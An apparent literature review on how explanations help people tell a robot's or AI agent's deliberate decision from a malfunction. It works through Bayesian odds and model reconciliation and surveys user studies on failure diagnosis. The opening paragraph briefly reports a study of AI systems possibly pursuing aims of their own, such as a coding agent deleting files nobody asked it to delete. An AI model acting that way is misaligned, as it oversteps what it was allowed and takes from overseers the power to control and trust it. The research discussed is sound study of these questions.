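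It can be unclear whether an AI system acted on purpose or made a mistake. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents in which AI systems may have pursued aims of their own, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing another goal, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's automatic classifier was instructed to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but according to the study, the assumption will probably become less plausible for some behaviours as models get better at complex tasks.

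### Is "malfunction" a judgement about responsibility?

The nurse and the technician disagree partly about who has to do something. The 2015 definitions already contain judgements of this kind that inspecting the wiring can't settle, such as what one can "justifiably expect" of a robot and how much effort a maker must put into an alternative before a harm counts as avoidable.

The debate that followed was also largely about blame. De Haas and Houkes object that the 2015 argument gives software engineers more responsibility than the makers of other artefacts have. Buda and colleagues reply that de Haas and Houkes merely move some of the blame for the *EVE Online* bug to Windows engineers, for letting the update delete the file. In a summary of their paper, de Haas and Houkes say that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single, clear answer.

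The choice of word can also shift responsibility. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the GPT-4o episode an "AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. "Bug" suggests a technical fault, whereas OpenAI's own phrase, "the wrong call", suggests that people at the company made a bad decision.

Still, responsibility alone can't determine what counts as a malfunction. A dead sensor has malfunctioned no matter who pays to replace it, and *Who Owns This Agent?* explicitly separates the operator's intent from the question of whether the operator is responsible. Judgements about responsibility matter most for distinguishing side effects from unintended learned behaviour, since the two may have the same causes and differ only in whether they were foreseen.

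### How researchers classify the failures of agents

Engineers who repair language-model agents mostly avoid these questions and classify failures by where they occur. The best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers 1,642 records of agents working together and lists 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises them under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results. *ToMAS* (2026) takes MAST as evidence that most failures come from poor specification and coordination rather than weak underlying models. If so, a technician who tested each agent separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

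Some schemes use terms that seem to separate decisions from malfunctions but mean something else. *UniACE* (2026) separates decision-level failures from execution-level ones such as running out of time, but its decision-level failures include output in the wrong format, which nobody would call a choice. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of chips but crushes them with its grip. The paper calls this misalignment, a term that elsewhere suggests wrong goals, although the user would probably think the robot was clumsy.

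*AgentRx* (2026) gets closer with a checklist. To label a step as a failure to follow the plan, a judge must establish that the agent had the right goal and all the information it needed but still departed from the plan or policy. This works only where someone has written the policy down, so it would catch a robot that broke the hospital's rule but is little help with a habit that no policy mentions.

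*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sorts failures by their remedy: repairing the software around the agents, changing an agent's role, or supplying missing knowledge. It rejects the idea that there is a true classification to discover. That is reasonable when the goal is repair, and it would suit the nurse, who mainly needs to know whom to call.

Classifying a failure by its remedy still requires someone to have decided that it was a failure. *UniACE* analyses only runs that did not meet the benchmark's definition of success, which may not match what a hospital wants from its robots.

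## What must an explanation contain to tell a decision from a malfunction?

Suppose the nurse asks the robot why it stopped, and its screen reads "Stopped for safety reasons". Like "The navigation software issued a stop command", this could be true whether a rule or a dead sensor stopped the robot. So she still doesn't know whether to leave it where it is or call a technician.

The message on the screen can help her tell a decision from a malfunction only if it is more likely to appear in one case than in the other. Before reading it, she already thinks some causes are more probable than others. If a working robot and a faulty one would show the same words equally often, the message gives her no reason to change her mind.

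### Odds before and after a message

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes this exact. For the moment, let "decision" mean that the robot is following a rule and "fault" that one of its parts has failed, and leave the learned habit aside:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message | decision) / P(message | fault)

The prior odds are the odds of a decision rather than a fault before the nurse reads the message, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(message | decision) is the probability that the robot would show this message if it were following a rule. The fraction is the likelihood ratio.

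Here is an example with invented figures. The robots have been breaking down a lot, so the nurse starts out thinking a fault three times as likely as a decision, which makes the prior odds 1 to 3. Then the screen reads "Robots may not enter Ward 6: infection control rule 14". She looks up rule 14, and it does bar robots from Ward 6. Say that a robot following a rule would cite it in this checkable way with probability 0.6, since it might also show something vaguer. A faulty robot would do so with probability 0.05, because a sensor can fail at a door that a rule happens to cover. The calculation is then

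1/3 × 0.6/0.05 = 1/3 × 12 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of a decision. Its probability has risen from 25 to 80 per cent.

The message "Stopped for safety reasons" might have a probability of 0.9 whether the robot is following a rule or broken. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3. The message doesn't help the nurse tell which it is, because she would expect it in either case.

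A missing citation is also evidence, because it makes a malfunction more likely. With the same figures, a robot following a rule fails to give a checkable citation with probability 0.4, and a faulty robot fails to give one with probability 0.95, so the odds of a decision fall to about 1 to 7. This holds only if the robot can cite rules. A trolley with no screen never cites one, so the missing citation doesn't help show why it stopped.

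*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) bases explanations of machine predictions on the logarithm of this ratio, the "weight of evidence". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the nurse's prior log odds are −1.58, the rule citation adds 3.58, and the total of 2 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

Keeping the prior separate helps prevent people from overlooking base rates, as they often do. A fever may double the odds that a patient has flu, but if flu is rare, the patient still probably doesn't have it. Even some of the ten machine learning practitioners whom Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed struggled with prior probabilities, although most could use the tool to answer questions. A nurse who overlooks the base rate can wrongly conclude either that the system made a decision or that it malfunctioned.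 If nearly every stop in the past year came from a bad batch of sensors, a fault may still be more likely than a decision, even with a good rule citation.

Further evidence also changes the odds, but only by what it adds to the evidence before it. Suppose the robot also reports that it passed a self-test, which working robots pass nine times in ten and faulty ones three times in ten. That triples the odds to 12 to 1. But if the test only checks that the sensor returns a number, a sensor stuck on "wall" will pass too, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

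### Taking an answer at its word

A listener can learn more from the word "because" than the sentence states. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give the example of Alice, who comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why, and she answers that she was in Rome. Bob knows that she would have a tan if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else, such as a salon visit, had tanned her. Five combinations of these facts are consistent with the tan. Being in Rome was a cause of it in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so Bob can infer that it was sunny in Rome even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

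In the simplest version of their model, the listener takes the answer as true and rules out every situation in which it would be false. In fuller versions, he also considers why the speaker chose that answer over others. The nurse does this when she notices that the robot hasn't cited a rule, but she can't so easily assume that its answer is true. A robot with a dead sensor may say it stopped because there is a wall in the doorway. She has to consider how likely each kind of robot is to produce that message. Even a false message can be informative. If she can see that the doorway is open, the robot's claim that there is a wall is strong evidence of a fault.

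Evidence can point to a cause without being an explanation. If a colleague mentions that three other robots' sensors failed this week, the nurse has good reason to suspect a fault, but those failures didn't stop this robot. Harding and colleagues hold that whatever follows "because" must be a cause of the event. To settle the nurse's question, an explanation must therefore both name a cause and be hard to produce if that cause is absent.

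Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it could improve somebody's decisions. They prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Real people may still benefit, since they don't notice everything that follows from what they know. The nurse at the doorway can see the output, which is that the robot has stopped, but she doesn't have the depth readings or the list of forbidden rooms. A message that gave her these could help her even if she reasoned perfectly.

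How much evidence she needs depends on what she might do with it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that pushing the robot into a ward it is barred from by a rule does ten times as much harm as leaving a broken robot at the door. She should then push only if the odds of a fault are above 10 to 1. They were 3 to 1 before she read about rule 14 and 1 to 4 afterwards, so she shouldn't push in either case, but the message still matters because it changes whom she calls.

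### Correcting the nurse's model

Citing the rule works by changing what the nurse believes about the robot. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, have described such changes formally. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complain that planning systems had mostly explained themselves in a "soliloquy" that made sense only to someone who already knew how the system worked. They propose model reconciliation, which means explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the system until the plan makes sense in it.

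A model here consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. Let *R* be the robot's model and *H* the human's idea of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. The robot has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model, so C(π, R) = C*(R). The plan puzzles the human when it isn't optimal in hers. An explanation is a set of corrections *E*, each of which brings *H* closer to *R*, and it is complete when

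C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Once the user accepts the corrections to her model, she can't think of a better plan than the AI's. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. In their later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe that the user doesn't have to state a foil (an alternative plan), because under the corrected model the AI's plan is at least as good as any she might have had in mind.

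Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects Fetch to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so stopping to tuck in its arm looks pointless. Telling them just that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the extra step.

That explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the robot. If she learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching step and find the plan puzzling again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, consisting of two corrections in Fetch's case, that no further true information about the robot can invalidate.

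The smallest explanation is often much shorter than a full account of the robot. In two of the three sets of test problems, the robot's and the human's models differed in ten places, and one to three corrections were enough. In the third set, the models differed in five places, and four or all five corrections were needed. With ten differences, finding the smallest explanation took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours. The method also assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the human's model, and no hospital robot has an accurate copy of a nurse's model.

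### A rule, a jammed wheel and a wall that isn't there

In the nurse's model, the robot's goal is to get the supplies to the bed, and it can drive through any open doorway, so its best plan is to go in. The explanation first needs to correct the rules: entering Ward 6 requires a permission that the robot lacks, so it has no way of reaching the bed. The explanation also needs to correct the goal, which at this ward is to wait at the door until someone collects the supplies. With both corrections, stopping is the best thing the robot can do.

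Now suppose a wheel has jammed. The robot planned to go in, and nothing in its model makes stopping part of that plan. The nurse needs a cause explanation, and "the left wheel jammed" is enough.

This suggests that the robot's behaviour may be a decision if a plausible correction to its goals, rules or facts makes the behaviour sensible. If no such correction does, something else must have caused it.

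The word "may" is necessary because of the dead sensor. That robot's model contains a wall in the doorway. Adding the wall to the nurse's model would make the stop seem sensible, and would meet the formal requirement that the correction match the robot's model. But model reconciliation assumes that the human's model needs correcting, and here the robot's model is wrong because there is no wall. A full explanation of this stop needs a reason (the robot registered a wall) followed by a cause (the sensor is dead). The nurse would misjudge the case if she heard only the reason.

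The learned habit also passes the test. If training has in effect attached a high penalty to doorways, correcting the nurse's idea of the robot's penalties makes sense of the stop. The correction would be true, but it leaves out whether anybody chose that penalty, which is what distinguishes a rule from an unintended learned behaviour.

### Enough corrections can excuse anything

Someone could object that the test is too easy to pass. If the robot's goal is to stand in doorways, then stopping in one is optimal. If it drives in circles, its goal may be to polish the floor. Dennett's example of the man under the tree raises the same problem, because any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and desires.

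Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the invented goal of standing in doorways is a single correction, while the true explanation took two. People also seem to prefer smaller explanations. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that Miller describes, people explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose a single disease over a combination of diseases unless the combination was much more probable.

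The better reply to the objection is that each correction must be checkable against something other than the behaviour it was brought in to explain. The nurse can read Rule 14 and check whether it stops other robots at the same door. If the correction is that the robot is inclined to stand in doorways, the nurse can watch it at the next doorway and drop the idea if it drives straight through. An uncheckable correction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds, because anyone can make one up as easily for a broken robot as for a working one. The 0.05 in the example was low because few faulty robots would cite a rule that exists and covers that ward.

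As a safeguard, Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's model. They point out that the planner could otherwise give explanations that contradict its own model. But the nurse can't inspect the model to check that a correction agrees with it, and the example of the imaginary wall shows that agreement wouldn't be enough anyway.

Even a checked correction can mislead her. If the sensor happened to fail outside Ward 6, rule 14 exists and applies there, but the robot is still broken. She can test for this by sending the robot to a doorway that no rule covers.

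Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes this and adds that users value some corrections more than others that are formally just as good. "Ward 6 is closed to robots" and "wards with a red sign are closed to robots" might explain the stop equally well. A planner that counts corrections would rate them the same, but the nurse should ask for whichever she can check more easily.

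### What to put in the message

Five kinds of content would help the nurse, because each should differ from one cause to another.

| What the message reports | If a rule stopped the robot | If a learned habit stopped it | If the depth sensor failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | A rule that covers this ward and that she can look up | No rule | No rule, except by coincidence |
| What would have changed the outcome | Taking the ward off the list | Different training | A working sensor |
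| Whether it will happen again | At this ward, with every robot | At many doorways, with every robot of this model | At many doorways, with this robot only |
| What the sensor returned | An open doorway | An open doorway | A wall |
| Error records | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | Possibly a lost signal or a failed test |

The first row distinguishes a rule from both alternatives only if the message names the rule. Some explanations in the dog-walking study did not name it.

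According to Vaassen, understanding the cause of an outcome includes knowing what would have changed it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way to find this out. The system turns the user's question into a constraint and plans again. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't go in, the robot works out a plan in which it must go in and reports the result. A robot following the rule would report that the plan breaks rule 14. One with a dead sensor would report that it can't find a way through, and one with a jammed wheel might return the plan it already had.

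A user can also ask such questions about other situations. *EAGER*, Srivastava's set of slides on communication between robots and people, suggests interviewing a robot whose workings nobody can see by asking it to predict what would happen if it carried out a given series of actions. In tests on seven planning problems, the method needed between 37 and 203 questions to work out what the system could do. A nurse won't ask that many, but one well-chosen question may be enough, such as whether the robot would enter the ward across the corridor.

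Explaining whether the robot will stop again is useful because the nurse can check the prediction later. If the robot's message includes a prediction that it will stop here tomorrow but go into Ward 7, the nurse can see whether it does both. This check is harder when the cause is intermittent, such as a loose cable that stops the robot on Monday but not on Tuesday, or a rule that applies only during visiting hours.

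The sensor reading is probably the most useful item for a nurse at the door, who can compare it with what she sees, though it can't help her tell the rule from the habit. For an AI agent that books rooms or edits files, the equivalent is the reply from its software tools. "The calendar service timed out" points to a fault, while "the calendar service refused because bookings over two hours need approval" points to a policy. A bare "access denied" could come from either a policy or an expired login, so the agent should pass on the full reply.

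An error record of a lost depth signal a second before the stop makes a fault much more likely. An empty error record is weaker evidence against a fault, because a faulty sensor that keeps reporting a plausible wall may never trigger an error. The time of each error also matters, since a low-battery warning from last week has little to do with today's stop.

An explanation that stops as soon as the behaviour makes sense may leave out details that would help someone rule out a fault. "Robots may not enter Ward 6" is a complete explanation in the planners' sense, at least with the correction to the goal, even though it omits the sensor reading.

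### Goals explain successes, and preconditions explain failures

People also accept different explanations for actions that succeed and actions that don't. Miller's survey describes a study in which Leddo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of ordinary actions, such as Fred going to a restaurant. People rated his goal (he was hungry) above a precondition (he had money in his pocket), and rated the two together higher still, even though two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. For actions that failed or remained unfinished, people rated a single cause above the combination.

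McClure and Hilton, whose work Miller also reports, compared actions that went ahead with actions blocked by an unmet precondition. Goals were important in both cases, but the precondition mattered more when it had blocked the action. If Fred comes back without a coffee, saying that he didn't have enough money explains more than saying that he wanted one. Lombrozo suggests that people look for a mechanism behind a failure because nobody intends to fail, so there is no goal to explain it.

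This fits the likelihood account well. The robot has the same goal of taking supplies to the bed whether a rule or a dead sensor stopped it, so a message that gives only this goal has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The unmet precondition differs between the two cases. The robot needs both permission and a working sensor to enter the ward, and the nurse wants to know which it lacked. "I was unable to enter the ward" has the right form for explaining a failure, but it could mean that the robot lacked either one.

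If the robot was following the hospital's rule, though, the stop was a success, and its goal was to keep an infection out. That goal explains why the robot stopped, whereas the delivery only explains why it was in the corridor. A designer who follows McClure and Hilton must therefore determine whether the stop was a success or a failure before choosing what the explanation should cite.

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, similarly distinguish two kinds of why-question, "how come?" and "what for?", a distinction they take from Dennett. In their example, someone asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. It could answer "how come?" by saying that the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or "what for?" by saying that the user will then have a cold drink to take out later. They consider "what for?"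 the more important question.

The answer about the brother is more useful for ruling out a malfunction because the user can open the refrigerator and see whether the drink is gone. The other answer would sound just as reasonable from a robot that had mistaken the pantry for the refrigerator.

### The robot's reasons and its designer's

An explanation can give a robot's reasons correctly and still leave out its designer's. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) argues that explaining only the robot can mislead users by drawing their attention away from the designer, and its framework separates the two explanations. In the paper's example, a robot recommends a route that passes several advertisements. The robot's explanation is that it is too wide for the narrow gap on the other route. The designer's explanation is that somebody wanted people to see the advertisements,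 so they put boxes beside the gap and turned the robot to face the other way.

The robot's part of the explanation is ordinary model reconciliation. The designer's part must show that every optimal plan for the robot in the current set-up also achieves the designer's goal. It must also show that if something under the designer's control had been different, such as the position of the boxes, the robot would have had an optimal plan that did not achieve that goal.

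The robot's explanation for staying out of Ward 6 is that the ward is on its list of forbidden rooms. The hospital's explanation is that managers put it there to contain an infection, and that the robot would have gone in if they hadn't. That last claim helps tell a decision from a fault. If a faulty sensor had stopped the robot, changing the list wouldn't have got it moving, so the claim would be false. This test doesn't identify every chosen behaviour, though. Caglar and colleagues note that there may be no such counterfactual when the original set-up already served the designer's goal and nobody had to change it.

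The method also requires someone to propose the designer's goal before checking whether it fits, and a wrong goal might fit by accident. Suppose every sensible route for the robot happens to pass a vending machine, and moving a cupboard would open up a route that doesn't. Someone using the method could then wrongly infer that the designer wanted to increase vending machine sales. The objection about excusing anything therefore applies to designers too, and so does the reply. A dated memo from the infection control team would be better evidence than the fit alone.

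Caglar and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, in three groups of 40. Each person guided robots through six scenarios and could accept the recommended route, which led past advertisements, or choose another. One group saw no explanations, one saw the robot's, and one saw both the robot's and the designer's. Participants received a fixed payment, and avoiding the advertisements saved them a few seconds each time, so the route without advertisements served their interests.

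In the scenarios with two routes, people chose the route without advertisements 55.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the robot's explanation, and 18.3 per cent when they also saw the designer's. People who saw both explanations trusted the designer most (0.77), followed by those who saw only the robot's (0.71) and those who saw none (0.65). In the other three scenarios, one of the routes was impassable for the robot. People chose that route 45.8 per cent of the time without an explanation, 24.2 per cent with the robot's and 30.9 per cent with both.

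Participants' comments suggest that they understood the designer's explanation, even though its result looks like a failure. Several correctly described what the designer wanted. One thought the designer wanted the advertisements to be passed, so avoiding them might mean "failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues conclude that a few seconds were too little to set participants' interests against the designer's. It is also possible that people in a paid study take any stated aim as an instruction. A nurse who learns that the managers want robots kept out of Ward 6 might likewise follow a rule that she would do better to question.

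All six robots worked as their designer intended. The participants had to judge whose interests a recommendation served, but never whether a robot was broken.

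## Do explanations help users tell the two apart in experiments?

People can like an explanation and still be no better at working out what happened. To test whether an explanation would help the nurse, researchers have to know why the robot stopped, ask people what they think the cause was, and count how many are right. Some experiments have done this with robots and AI agents that failed, but many others measured only trust or satisfaction.

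### Naming the cause of a robot's failure

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what a robot that has failed should tell someone with no technical training. They showed 70 people simulations of a Fetch robot moving objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each person saw six failures without an explanation, as a baseline, and then twelve more. For every failure, participants had to identify the cause and suggest a solution.

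During the last twelve failures, one group still received no explanation. The shortest explanation, "Robot could not find the object", included only the failed action. Other versions added the reason, the last step the robot had completed, or both. People who received the fullest version learned that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view.

People diagnosed faults better when the explanation included the reason than when they got no explanation (p = 0.001) or one that left the reason out (p = 0.014). Mentioning the last completed step also helped compared with no explanation (p = 0.003). When the fault was inside the robot and nothing in the scene revealed it, only the fullest explanation was significantly better than none. The evidence that explanations helped people choose a remedy was weaker.

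These results are encouraging, but the design partly guaranteed them, because an explanation that includes the reason tells people the answer. Each group also had only 13 to 15 people. In a second experiment, with 41 people, a trained model wrote the explanations, and participants who read them were again better at diagnosing failures than those who read nothing. Versions of this model produced exactly the right wording 82 per cent of the time on average, but had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others.

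Das and colleagues also say they didn't use rationales like those from the *Frogger* program because those couldn't distinguish between failures that look alike, such as a robot that can't reach an object and one that can't see it.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested explanations that were true but didn't settle the cause. They showed 186 people three videos each of a real Fetch robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray of gearbox parts called a caddy. In one video the screw bin was empty, in another the experimenter moved the bin, and in another the caddy was out of reach. The robot gave a different type of message in each video that a participant saw:

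- The bare message was "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive message named the failed action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- The proactive message named the condition that the robot had found to be violated, and came before the robot attempted the action.

Participants then chose the cause from a list.

| What went wrong | Correct after the bare message | Correct after the failed action | Correct after the violated condition |
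|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of participants wrongly concluded from the message about the failed action that the robot had failed to detect screws in it, compared with 5 per cent after the bare message. The robot was working properly and had truthfully reported that it hadn't detected a screw, but a bad camera could have produced the same report. In a factory, people who made this mistake might have checked the camera when they only needed to refill the bin.

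LeMasurier and colleagues found that the message about the failed action also made people feel better informed than they were. Averaged over the three failures, correct answers rose from 39 per cent with the bare message to only 45 per cent, while ratings of how much the explanation had helped doubled from 2.4 to 4.9 out of 7. Trust and confidence also rose significantly.

Naming the violated condition raised the average to 73 per cent correct. Some of that gain might be due to timing, because this message also came earlier than the others, and the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of content. Timing seems unlikely to account for all of it, because this message contained much more information about the cause.

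### When an odd action is deliberate

In both of these experiments, something had prevented the robot from finishing its task. *REX* is instead about robots that change their plans on purpose. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household has told it to keep off the counter because of painting work, so it puts them on the kitchen table. The user doesn't know about the other instruction and may think the robot got it wrong. *REX* cites earlier findings that people often mistake intentional but unexpected behaviour for an error.

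The online part of the study had 162 participants, with 27 reading each of six stories. Each participant saw four versions of their story. In one, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In the other three, it carried out an alternative plan, and its explanation differed in each: the general type of conflict, the reason for the conflict, or the reasons for both the conflict and the new plan.

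| What the robot explained | Called the explanation helpful | Called the action appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it took no action | 13.5% | 24.6% |
| The type of conflict | 58% | 47.5% |
| The reason for the conflict | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| The reasons for the conflict and the new plan | 93.2% | 76.5% |

Only the last three rows show the effect of detail, because the robot in the first row also failed to act. In those rows, more detail made the same kind of action look more appropriate. Trust and satisfaction were also higher when the robot gave reasons than when it named only the type of conflict. One participant wrote that, thanks to the explanation, they now understood the new plan as "an intentional, thought-through action".

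The nurse needs to reach that conclusion if a rule stopped her robot. But *REX* didn't test whether people could identify a deliberate action. Every new plan in its stories was deliberate, so a participant who believed whatever the robot said would have been right each time. The same participant might also have believed a broken robot that put the groceries on the wrong surface and then gave a nonexistent rule about the counter as its reason.

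Good reasons did not always persuade people either, and understanding that an action was deliberate can give them grounds to object to it. In the story where the robot couldn't walk the dogs and opened the back door for them instead, 65 per cent of responses to the new plan called it inappropriate, mostly because of the danger to the dogs and the house. In a follow-up, 24 people talked to a physical robot about similar cases, and several of those who discussed safety risks wanted the robot to stop and involve them before trying an alternative.

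### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Researchers can study learned habits by planting one in a model. They might train a classifier on pictures in which every bird appears against the sky, so that it learns to recognise the sky instead of the bird. They then give people an explanation of the classifier's predictions and see whether they notice that it relies on the sky.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies animals. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breed the model had predicted, and a heat map of the parts of the picture that had supposedly mattered most. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 to 5, and gave their reasons. Some models were sound, while others had learned to rely on the background, had been trained on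 mislabelled pictures, had lost some of their learned weights, or were shown breeds missing from their training data.

Participants easily rejected the models that named the wrong breeds, but because of the wrong names and seldom because of the heat maps. The maps did give them a clue about the model that relied on the background. For each of the three types of map, most participants noticed that it didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. Even so, their median ratings of the model were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended it. For the model trained on wrongly labelled pictures, the medians were 1, 2 and 1.

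The model with lost weights is the closest case here to a dead sensor, since a programming error can reset weights by accident. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Several explanation methods still produced almost the same heat map. A map that looks the same whether or not the upper layers work can't help anyone detect that fault.

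In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran another experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the models might rely on irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a list of influential training pictures, or scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts.

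People who weren't warned what might be wrong gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made them less enthusiastic, but they didn't reject the model. The list of training pictures also lowered the rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so it may only have made people more cautious. Among people who were warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. Those who saw no explanation still gave it a 4.

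Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such tools can confirm a visible flaw that users already suspect but are poor at alerting them to one they don't. Heat maps could also raise false alarms; in tests on X-rays, they highlighted a hospital's printed tag even when the model wasn't using it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues from a different measure that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws. But that measure evaluates the explanation methods, and a person looking at a heat map may miss a difference that a calculation detects.

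Both experiments with people measured how willing participants were to recommend a model, but neither scored their diagnoses. Someone can reject a faulty model without knowing what is wrong with it. Participants could also judge the predictions to some extent themselves, because most people know something about dogs. The 2020 paper leaves open whether people would rely more on explanations in a field they know nothing about, as a nurse might with depth sensors even though she is an expert on her ward.

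### Finding the fault in an agent's record

An AI agent usually leaves a record of its prompts, its replies and the tools it used, which in principle gives a user far more information than a silent robot does. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, tested how much twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates could learn from such a record. Half used the ordinary logs, and the other half used a debugger that presents the run as a conversation, summarises each event in a sentence, and shows every change the agent made to the code.

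Participants had 12 minutes on each of two tasks to find a bug in the program that connects the language model to its tools. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with the logs and 6 of 10 with the debugger, where the researchers excluded one person who already knew the agents. But the two groups scored almost the same on 14 separate questions about what an agent had done, with medians of 64 and 67 per cent. Following what an agent did is apparently easier than working out which part of the system failed.

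One of the bugs resembles the case of the sensor that reports a plausible wall. The agent tried to edit some code and the tool reported success, but the program never applied the edit. Someone reading the log would see a sensible decision followed by a confirmation, while the debugger's view of the actual files showed that nothing had changed. According to Hutter and Pradel, the debugger helped partly because it showed people information that was very hard to get from the log.

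The study is too small to show how large the benefit is. For each bug, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with the debugger. The researchers report both differences as significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) had ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examine three failures by a coding agent. They were given the raw record for one failure, the record plus a general chatbot's explanation for another, and a structured report with a diagram and suggested fixes for the third. The developers' accuracy in identifying the root cause was 42, 68 and 89 per cent respectively. The others scored 18, 52 and 76 per cent.

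These are large gains in diagnosis rather than satisfaction. But the paper is inconsistent about the failures it studied, attributing 1 of 32 to planning in one place and 43.8 per cent in another. The finding that a readable summary helps is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much it helps.

The correct answer is harder to establish for an agent than for a robot with an empty screw bin. Researchers often rely on someone's judgement about which step went wrong. *FALAT* (2026) uses a popular collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. Those labels are the answer key for scoring language models, and they don't measure how accurate the people were.

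*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check such labels. The method restarts an agent from different points in a failed run and estimates how often it succeeds from each. A step did damage only if the agent's probability of success is lower after it than before it. If an agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time both before and after a clumsy search, the search did no damage, even though it may look like the mistake.

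Four advanced language models judged a set of failed programming runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66 per cent of their labels, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at the marked step. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the decisive step. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges also marked mistakes in at least 80 per cent of runs that had succeeded. Three models did better in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), locating the critical step 41 to 44 per cent of the time on average, but answers up to three steps early also counted as correct.

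These results are about models, so they don't show how well people would do. They still matter because many users will ask a chatbot to explain why an agent failed. A judge that finds mistakes in successful runs is also likely to find one when the agent was properly following a policy, which could lead the user to mistake a decision for a malfunction.

### Reasons that contain no information

A well-known experiment suggests that people may accept a reason even if they learn nothing from it. In a study published in 1978 by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked 120 people to let them go first at a copying machine. When the person asking had only a few pages, 60 per cent agreed to a plain request, 94 per cent agreed if the person mentioned being in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone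 using the machine.

The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none (24 per cent in both cases), while saying they were in a rush raised agreement to 42 per cent. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that even for a small favour people agreed more readily to some reasons than to others, so they must have been paying attention to the reasons. The original experiment only weakly supports the popular claim that any "because" will do. It fits the narrower claim that people don't examine a reason when little depends on it.

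Malin Eiband and her colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust, so it doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped anyone understand a recommendation.

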